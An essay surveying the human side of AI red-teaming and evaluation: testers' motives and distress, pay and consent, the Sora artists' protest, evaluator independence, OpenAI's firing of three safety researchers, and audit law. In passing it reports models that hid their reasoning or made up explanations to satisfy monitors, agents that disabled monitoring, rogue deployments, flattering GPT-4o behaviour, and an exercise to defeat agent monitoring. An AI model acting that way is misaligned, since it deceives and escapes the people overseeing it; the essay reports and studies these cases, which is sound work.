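Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) wrote in their workshop proposal, *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, that few people, if any, had studied red-teaming itself, and that non-disclosure agreements often hide it. Two of the co-authors led red-teaming work at OpenAI and Microsoft.

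### Curiosity, fun and worry

Just after ChatGPT came out, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models (*Summon a Demon and Bind It*, 2023). They approached the most active people in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The group included professors, engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most attacked the models in their own time.

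Most testers also said they did it for fun, and one asked, "Does it need a purpose?" Many were curious about what the models would do, and many worried about the harm they could cause. One hoped to show that the safeguards fail against a clever opponent, so that people would stop believing Sam Altman had AI under control. Another wanted to warn software developers that some products shouldn't be built while hidden instructions can still hijack a model. Both hoped their attacks would make people trust the technology less.

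A third interviewee said a real improvement might make people careless. If developers make false answers rare enough, users forget what such answers look like and stop checking for them, even when nobody has exaggerated the quality of the testing.

Inie and colleagues looked for enthusiasts who shared their work in public. People who found the work upsetting and stopped, or whose contracts kept them quiet, had little chance of being included. Of the 12 women and other non-male practitioners they approached, only four agreed to talk. One interviewee later helped analyse the interviews. The researchers wanted to map the range of motives, not to measure how common each was, so the study is a poor guide to what a developer's own staff think today.

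### Whether anyone acts on the findings

The same interviewees saw attacks stop working from week to week, which suggests that developers were reading their posts. But one professional couldn't recall a model their team had failed to break. Developers may have been blocking individual attacks without fixing the weakness behind them.

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports gloomier accounts from 17 people in China who worked for technology companies, outsourcing firms, universities and government projects. More than half had under a year's experience. Eleven said red-teaming began only after the software was built, when a serious finding would be expensive to fix.

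On the fifth day of one test, a tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid a lot of trouble later. Another tester's team attacked a weather-forecasting system and paused its sensors. Managers at first liked the team's fake disaster reports and thought the reports might attract attention on social media. Later the managers were furious and ordered the team to stop, although the defenders could not repair the flaw.

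A tester at an e-commerce company said that, as a policy, the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry on safety rules, because regulators would then be unlikely to single it out.

These accounts support the legitimation objection more directly than most of the other evidence. A company whose red team loses on purpose can still announce that its product survived a red-team attack. But each story comes from a single unnamed person, and Ren and colleagues didn't interview the bosses. Chinese regulation also shapes the work in ways that may not apply elsewhere. For example, one expert on a government project received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and had to test whether the chatbot would repeat them.

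Interviewers can guard against faulty or flattering memories by reading a person's work beforehand. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* draws on interviews with 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming data, with questions based on each person's papers and datasets. This makes it harder for interviewees to describe an idealised version of their work, although it doesn't reveal what a manager said in private.

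Developers occasionally confirm testers' accounts. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt "off". The update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. NBC Los Angeles' *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products* quotes the company's later admission that releasing it "was the wrong call". The testers were right, but OpenAI's measurements had looked good, and the testers had only an impression to set against them, which a manager can easily overrule.

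Neither Inie and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues set out to ask testers whether their work made releases easier to justify. Few interviewees raised the subject themselves, but the others may still have worried about it.

### Playing the villain for a living

Testers often have to read abusive material and also think of ways to produce it. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate content, label data or red-team AI systems, and interviewed 22. One red-teamer read white supremacist blogs to learn how people talked there, then used that language in tests.

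Some testers had symptoms of moral injury, the guilt or shame that people feel after doing or witnessing something that violates their beliefs. The researchers found that the better testers were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. One tester liked using a prepared list of prompts because it let them think, "I didn't come up with this."

The survey figures are less alarming than the interviews. On average, respondents rated their sleep between "fair" and "good", and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. People who spent more hours a day on the material without a break did sleep worse. The correlation was 0.43, so differences in hours account for roughly 18% of the variation in sleep. The survey can't show whether the hours caused the bad sleep, since a deadline might both lengthen the day and keep people awake.

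Only nine of the 67 workers surveyed did any red-teaming. Those nine typically spent 15 hours a week on the material, while most of the 67 spent 30 to 40. Companies also helped distribute the invitations, and may have sent them to workers who were coping well. So the survey shows that the strain exists, but not how many red-teamers suffer from it.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teaming carries a risk that content moderation doesn't, because the tester plays the abuser. The paper didn't survey testers, and relies on comparisons with other jobs, including acting, therapy and war photography. It also cites research on American veterans, in which those who had killed someone had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than those who hadn't, after allowing for how much violence they had seen.

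Killing a person is a very poor comparison for provoking a chatbot, but Pendse and colleagues describe a more relevant virtual-reality experiment. Volunteers who gave electric shocks to a simulated learner showed physical signs of stress, though they knew she wasn't real. They reacted less strongly, but still measurably, when she communicated only by text. This makes it plausible that a text conversation with a machine can upset the person steering it, but it doesn't show that the effect lasts. Pendse and colleagues also acknowledge that the red-teamers in Anthropic's early study felt positive about their tasks.

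Support for testers varies a great deal. Everyone in the survey by Zhang and colleagues had access to professional help, though only five of the nine red-teamers had used it. Most of the companies that Ren and colleagues heard about offered no formal support, and one tester felt partly responsible for the harm the work was doing to colleagues. At one company, men who disliked reviewing AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the job to women. This account comes mainly from one of the two women in the study.

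Software could take over some of this work, but *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that automation may leave people with fewer chances to develop expertise. It may also move the distress to someone else, because people have to label harmful material to train the tools meant to spare them from seeing it, as one of the Chinese testers pointed out. Eleven of 15 red-teamers in that study had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available.

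### Pay, credit and consent

The people who do this work have very different bargaining positions. Contracts vary, but the usual arrangements look roughly like this.

| Testers | Pay | Credit | Consent | Ways to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Salary, often with shares | Mostly goes to the company | May be unable to refuse a task | Can complain to managers, but risk their jobs if they go public |
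| Contracted experts | Fees, free use of the model or prestige | Sometimes thanked by name | Can decline the contract | Can complain to the developer, which can end their access |
| Crowdworkers | A small sum per task or hour | Rarely named | Can skip a task, but may lose the pay | Often deal only with a vendor |

Developers publish little about what they pay red-teamers. The best-known figures are for a related job, labelling abusive text. TIME reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for doing this for OpenAI, although OpenAI had agreed to pay their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour. These figures can't be taken as a typical rate for red-teaming, but they show how little of the developer's money may reach the worker. Gillespie and colleagues add that passing work to vendors in small pieces, often overseas, makes it harder to trace who is doing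 it and to enforce labour protections.

Testers can't properly consent to material that nobody has described to them. One person in *AURA* had expected "a really easy job". Others wanted to be warned about what they would see and how it might affect them, and one suggested asking recruits what they were comfortable with and offering alternative tasks. That would help salaried staff, but crowdworkers paid by the task would lose money by turning tasks down unless they were paid for those too.

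A tester from a group that is often insulted may notice a slur or stereotype that colleagues miss, but may also find the work more painful. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), a study in which members of such groups did the red-teaming, asks who benefits from including them. It argues that companies should treat them as experts rather than as extra crowdworkers who make the sample bigger. That would presumably mean paying them as experts too.

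### The artists who opened up Sora

By November 2024, OpenAI had given hundreds of artists early access to Sora, the video generator it had announced that February, but the public still couldn't use it. On 26 November, some of these artists, who were testing Sora unpaid and called themselves PR Puppets, protested by putting a page on Hugging Face that let anyone make videos using their access.

Artists testing OpenAI's Sora wrote in an open letter to "corporate AI overlords" that they had joined as early testers, red-teamers and creative partners. They now believed that OpenAI was luring them into "art washing", using their participation to present Sora as a useful tool for artists. They wrote that hundreds of people were finding bugs and giving feedback unpaid for a company valued at $150 billion. A few would win a competition to have their films screened, with minimal compensation. They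 added that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it.

The artists said they weren't against AI as a tool for art, and they encouraged others to try open-source video generators.

OpenAI suspended early access for all the artists after about three hours. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, said that participation was voluntary and that the artists did not have to give feedback or even use the tool. They only had to use Sora responsibly and not share confidential details. He said they had helped OpenAI choose new features and safeguards, and that the company would keep supporting artists through grants and events. OpenAI released Sora to paying customers on 9 December, 13 days after the protest.

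The two sides largely agree on the facts. Artists could leave whenever they liked, but OpenAI still benefited from their unpaid work and their names. The approval rule matters most because it kept artists who disliked Sora from freely showing people why. If they had resigned quietly, the public would have kept hearing only that artists were helping to develop it.

This is unusually direct evidence for the legitimation objection, since testers themselves said that a developer was using them for publicity. It also complicates the charge of complicity, because they say they understood the arrangement only after joining. But they complained about art and pay, and didn't claim that Sora was unsafe. They were also a small part of a programme with hundreds of members. The others may have been happy with the terms, or unhappy but unwilling to break their agreements.

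Few safety testers could responsibly share their access to a model as a protest. Someone testing an unfiltered model's knowledge of biological weapons would put strangers in danger by doing so. Such testers would have to protest by leaving or speaking out instead.

### Resignations and a letter

Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (February 2026) reported that several people had left AI companies or criticised them publicly. An Anthropic researcher left partly to write poetry, and an OpenAI researcher cited ethical concerns.

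On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon said he was leaving Anthropic, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). NDTV reported that he warned AI could kill all humans, and that he left before his equity vested. Giving up money is good evidence that he believed the warning, but not that he was right. Outsiders also can't tell from a resignation how many colleagues agree. Some who share the worry may stay because they think they can do more from inside, or because they can't afford to leave.

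More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which makes it hard to dismiss concern about the pace of AI development as the view of a few disgruntled staff. But salespeople could sign it as well as staff who had watched a model deceive its monitors, so the total is weak evidence of what testers in particular have seen. The signatories were also self-selected, and nobody knows how many colleagues read the letter and decided against signing.

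By then, some of their bosses were saying similar things. Axios quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as calling "racing forward at all costs" absurd given the stakes. That makes it safer for staff to express the same worry, but it may make their letter less informative, since agreeing with the chief scientist takes less courage than contradicting him.

### What staff told Axios in November

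The most specific warnings came from anonymous sources. In November 2026, Axios cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI thought some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, the sources described tests in which a model was difficult, and at times impossible, to control. Some models had hidden how they reached their answers or made up explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

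Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* says that some of the staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. In their reported replies, neither company disputes that its staff are worried. Some employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety, but IBTimes UK notes that the report doesn't include the executives' response.

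Anonymity lets people describe tests that their contracts forbid them to discuss, but it also lets them exaggerate without damaging their reputations. Readers can't tell how many of the sources ran the tests themselves and how many heard about them from colleagues. Two dozen people are a small fraction of two companies with thousands of employees, and Axios probably looked for those with something to say.

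OpenAI's own disclosures about Astra's less reliable reasoning and about agents that disabled monitoring support part of the story. They make it more believable that unreleased models mislead their monitors, but they can't confirm what happened in any particular test.

Staff who call a model dangerously powerful have a financial reason not to, since many of them probably own shares and a model that is too dangerous to sell earns their employer nothing. This counts against the cynical view that their warnings are advertising. The warnings also make a release harder to justify, while the legitimation objection predicts that they would make it easier. The objection applies more easily to what the public would have known without the leak, since there is usually no official record of an unreleased model.

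After the report, US congressman Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly. In a hearing, lawmakers could ask the employees which tests they had run, what the model did and which manager they told. Those who had signed confidentiality agreements would want legal protection before they answered.

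## The professional standing and independence of testers

A tester's warning is useful only if people believe it, and in 2026 critics attacked the evaluators' credibility from opposite sides. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading developers. Critics have also singled out evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to effective altruism.

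An evaluator who wants to please a developer will play down a model's risks, while one who wants to frighten the public will exaggerate them. Both accusations could still be true of the same person, who might exaggerate the risk of extinction but go easy on a company where their friends work.

### Who pays the evaluators

In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. Its total contributions in 2024 were $13.6 million (CNBC, 2026). The growth may be smaller than it looks, since donors can spread a commitment over several years, but $71 million is a lot for an organisation with fewer than 50 full-time staff.

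*New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes METR's first large grant, which came from a charitable funding scheme that also backed the research institute RAND. METR's website now lists donors including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, people at the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AISI. METR refuses money from AI companies and donations from frontier developers' employees. A small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models.

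This protects METR from pressure by developers but not by donors. People who fear that humans will lose control of AI are likely to fund organisations that study loss of control, as METR does. That probably affects which questions evaluators ask more than which answers they report. A critic who cares about discrimination or working conditions could accept every number METR publishes and still object that the money should have funded work on those problems instead.

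Readers can better judge a tester's independence when they know how much each donor gave. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks, lists every donation of $70,000 or more on its *Support us* page. The largest recent one was $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a major funder of causes popular with effective altruists. METR's page lists its main donors but not the amounts.

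Other evaluators sell their services. Vals AI, which tests how well models do industry-specific work, told CNBC it had grown from eight employees to about 30 during the year. It announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its investors will presumably want it to keep growing, and many of its potential customers build or sell AI.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work. Fair pay could support a larger profession than donations can. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC what happens to an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?"

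Developers can get favourable reports even if no evaluator gives in to this pressure. Suppose five honest evaluators estimate how often a model evades its monitors and, because their methods differ, get 2%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 8%. A developer that rehires the one that got 2% will keep getting reassuring reports. To prevent this, someone other than the developer would have to choose the evaluator, as in the Gujarat trial.

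### Shared offices and personal ties

Much of the case against METR comes from its own disclosures. In a report quoted by NPR, METR says its access to unreleased models and free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also disclosed that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI companies' staff, and that some people involved in the evaluation it was reporting on had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies.

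Curi adds that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That answers the most serious suspicion about the investigation, but METR has since agreed to assess OpenAI again, where the relationship matters. METR could assign other staff to that assessment. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, it tries to balance the skills a project needs against possible bias.

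People also move between the two kinds of organisation. METR's chief executive came from OpenAI, and Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. Robin Bloomfield, who worked on nuclear safety before AI, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, which will "probably mean that their paths, their careers have crossed". The field consists of a few dozen organisations, according to Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI.

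This explains why conflicts of interest are common, but they can still do harm. Accountants also change jobs often, so US law bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. No comparable law covers AI evaluators. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, points out that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can evaluate models too. Many of them have fewer ties to developers, though they may find it harder to get access to the models.

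Access also limits what evaluators can say. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells staff not to use non-public knowledge when commenting on developers. They can say that METR found one company's model more capable than another's, but outside official statements they should avoid claims such as "No lab currently has anything close to being able to do this task." A developer would be unlikely to grant access without such a rule. But if an executive makes a misleading public claim, the outsiders most likely to recognise it as misleading may be unable to correct it until METR publishes something.

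### The charge of alarmism

Beliefs about AI create a weaker conflict of interest than money does, because nearly everyone competent to test it has them. Critics of effective altruism have a better argument when they complain that people with similar beliefs fund, employ and cite one another. In such a group, an unusual assumption about risk could go unchallenged even if everyone is honest.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), written for its supporters, describes a risk assessment that put a bound on the current danger from rogue deployments, in which AI agents run outside their developer's control. It also warns that more robust rogue deployments will become substantially more plausible in the coming months. METR would probably not have reported both the bound and the warning if it had wanted only to please developers or only to alarm people. Both statements could still be wrong,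 and a better check would be for a team with different beliefs to repeat the work using the same access.

The alternatives to METR that Curi describes have interests of their own, so choosing any of them would replace one suspected bias with another. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models. Rivals would have good reason to look hard for faults, but also to exaggerate them or copy what they saw. A former adviser to President Trump proposed the programmer John Carmack. Consulting firms such as Booz Allen already test AI for clients, and may be reluctant to offend them.

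### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* traces the dismissals to an article in The Information a month earlier, which claimed that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. While looking for the source, OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the three had used disappearing Signal messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

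Korbak had been the technical contact for that investigation. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he says OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, but says he had permission to discuss it and removed company secrets first. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's e-mail, which the company had given her for recruiting and failed to remove when she asked. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders.

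OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints a statement from OpenAI's research leaders, who say the breach went beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. They say the company doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns, forgives good-faith mistakes and generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She added that the company didn't object to Wang's e-mail access itself.

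Most of the public evidence fits both accounts. OpenAI had good reason to look for a leak, since a rival could profit from the design of its best model. It had also tolerated public criticism. AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* quotes a September post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. But OpenAI dismissed three outspoken safety researchers at once and, by their account, never explained in writing what they had mishandled.

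Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* points out that a company that had retaliated would have strong incentives not to admit it, so OpenAI's denial can't settle much. Nor can its refusal to give details. Zvi, though sceptical of the company, accepts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that it may have legal and ethical reasons to say little. OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak that he also disputed, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. A second disputed case makes suspicion more reasonable, but doesn't show that either dismissal was unjust.

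The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with outside evaluators, but it didn't. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tried to defeat OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. They found several new weaknesses, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. The agreements to embed evaluators followed in November.

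Still, the dismissals could make those evaluators less effective. Evaluators need staff to tell them where to look, and Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. Employees who don't know which rule the three broke can't be sure they are obeying it. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Apollo's agreement has clear rules on this, but those rules won't encourage staff to confide in Apollo.

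California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. The list doesn't include non-profit evaluators, so an employee who takes the same concern to one, such as METR, may have less protection.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that 20 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the three people it had dismissed had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups. They wrote that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff would learn more from specific answers than from another general assurance.

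### Researchers without a contract

Researchers who test the public version of a model without a contract are the most independent testers, but also the least protected.

Developers' terms of use commonly forbid bypassing safeguards, so a researcher who red-teams a model can breach the contract and lose their account. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Prosecution for a few hostile prompts is unlikely, because the Supreme Court narrowed the act in 2021 and the Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. But a company can still sue, and the department's policy covers security flaws, which may not include a chatbot's racist answers.

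In 2024, Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find, and not to suspend their accounts. They called the first promise a legal safe harbour and the second a technical one. They also suggested that independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies, to stop companies from protecting only friendly researchers.

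Many speakers at a workshop in October 2024 supported the idea, according to Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton University blog. They noted that software security already had legal protections, routes for reporting flaws and rewards for finding them. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, a former penetration tester, said his old job had rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when, but when he found flaws in AI he wrote a paper and published it. Telling the developer may not be enough, since one flaw can affect every company that builds on the model.

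Progress since then has been piecemeal. That same month, the US Copyright Office declined to exempt AI safety research from a ban on circumventing digital locks, partly because the researchers' main difficulties came from companies' terms of use. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws, published a standard promise to protect good-faith AI research, but researchers still depend on each company to adopt it.

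A safe harbour needs limits, or anyone who misuses a model could claim to be a researcher. Requiring people to report faults and avoid harming others would exclude many of those misusers.

### Which laws require outside testing

Developers can satisfy most of the current rules with their own tests.

| Jurisdiction | Rule or proposal | Position on outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act and voluntary code of practice | Encourages it, but requires only that developers test |
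| California | SB 53 | Requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| California | Two laws of September 2026 | Create a framework for independent verifiers and a registry of auditors |
| Illinois | Audit duty | Takes effect in 2028 |
| United States | White House accord | Voluntary |
| United States | FRONTIER Act | Proposed in July 2026, with provisions for independent verifiers |

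Under the EU's AI Act, a developer's own employees can do the required testing, but developers who sign the code of practice generally agree to use outside evaluators unless they can't find qualified ones or the model closely resembles one already shown to be safe. The European AI Office can also evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to help, in which case the developer doesn't choose the tester.

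California has done more to organise AI auditors than to create demand for them. CNBC reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September involving what Fathom calls independent verification organisations, private groups that a government would license to check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. A registry can help a developer or customer find an auditor, but it doesn't by itself make anyone hire one.

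The effect of Illinois's duty will depend on what the auditors have to examine. They might attack a model themselves, or only check that the developer followed its own safety plan. A company with a weak plan could pass the second kind of audit without any outsider running its model.

### What gives other professions their standing

Financial auditors are a useful comparison because the companies they examine pay them. The table describes auditors of listed companies in the United States.

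| Source of standing | Financial auditors | Penetration testers | Outside AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | State licence, plus registration with a national oversight board | Usually none, though many hold private certificates | None as a rule, though California is creating a registry |
| Liability | Investors can sue, and regulators can fine or bar them | Mostly under the client's contract | Mostly under contracts, with little case law |
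| Rotation | The lead partner must step aside after five years | Not generally required | Not required |
| Code of conduct | Binding rules on independence | Codes of industry bodies, plus written permission to attack | AEF-1 and their own policies, all voluntary |
| Agreed standard | Accounting rules | A scope agreed with the client | No general limit on acceptable risk |

AI evaluators currently have much more in common with penetration testers than with accountants. But a penetration tester mainly advises a system's owner, who bears the consequences if the advice is bad. An AI evaluator's role is closer to an accountant's in that the report may reassure people who never hired the evaluator and can't check the work.

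A licence alone wouldn't be enough. Arthur Andersen was a licensed firm with a professional code when it approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron had paid the firm about $52 million in 2000, more than half for work other than the audit. Congress responded by restricting the other services auditors could sell to their clients, setting up regular inspections, and having a board committee choose the auditor instead of the managers. Comparable rules for AI would probably rule out Accenture as Anthropic's evaluator, given their other business together.

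Accountants also have a right to inspect financial records. METR had no similar right when it wrote *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. The piece describes informal pilots, some non-public access and free computing, but no formal commitment from any developer. Anthropic's later terms are much better, but they still come from a contract the developer agreed to.

Other safeguards would be harder to copy. If investors or victims could sue evaluators, evaluators might work more carefully, or they might protect themselves with narrow tests and long disclaimers. A non-profit with 50 employees couldn't survive many large claims. Rotating whole organisations would be difficult because few exist and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Rotating the lead evaluator every few years seems more practical, and would at least interrupt friendships with the developer's staff.

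### Whether a legal mandate would help

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that developers "have all the bargaining power". He said the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. A law could, for example, set a minimum testing time. Evaluators could also publish bad results with less fear, provided the developer couldn't replace them.

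Mandatory testing would answer one part of the legitimation objection, the critics' claim that voluntary tests weaken the case for regulation, because a compulsory test is itself regulation. But it could still become a substitute for stricter rules. A developer can advertise a legally required examination by licensed experts more persuasively than a week of voluntary testing by a non-profit. If the law doesn't specify which results should prevent a release, the developer could advertise the examination after almost any result.

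Freedman warned CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on developers for revenue may "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing lets a government punish those who do, but developers can still choose the most lenient licensed evaluator, so how evaluators are assigned to developers matters as much as whether they are licensed.

An earlier California bill, SB 813, would have given developers of certified models a legal defence against some claims for injury or property damage. Certification could therefore have reduced victims' chances of compensation, as well as reassuring the public. Supporters could reply that the defence would persuade developers to submit to tests they would otherwise avoid. That trade is fair only if the tests prevent more harm than the threat of those lawsuits would have.

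Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the two laws that Newsom signed, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote that the company would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments. The endorsements don't show whether the tests will be strict. Critics may see them as proof that the industry expects mandatory audits to be easy, but a careful developer also benefits when its less careful rivals have to pay for the same tests.

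A mandate would also make testers' help essential in Lepora and Goodin's sense. Evaluators who signed off on a model they thought dangerous would therefore bear more of the blame, but they would also have more power to prevent its release. A developer can ignore one refusal today, but under a mandate it couldn't lawfully launch a model that every licensed evaluator refused to assess.
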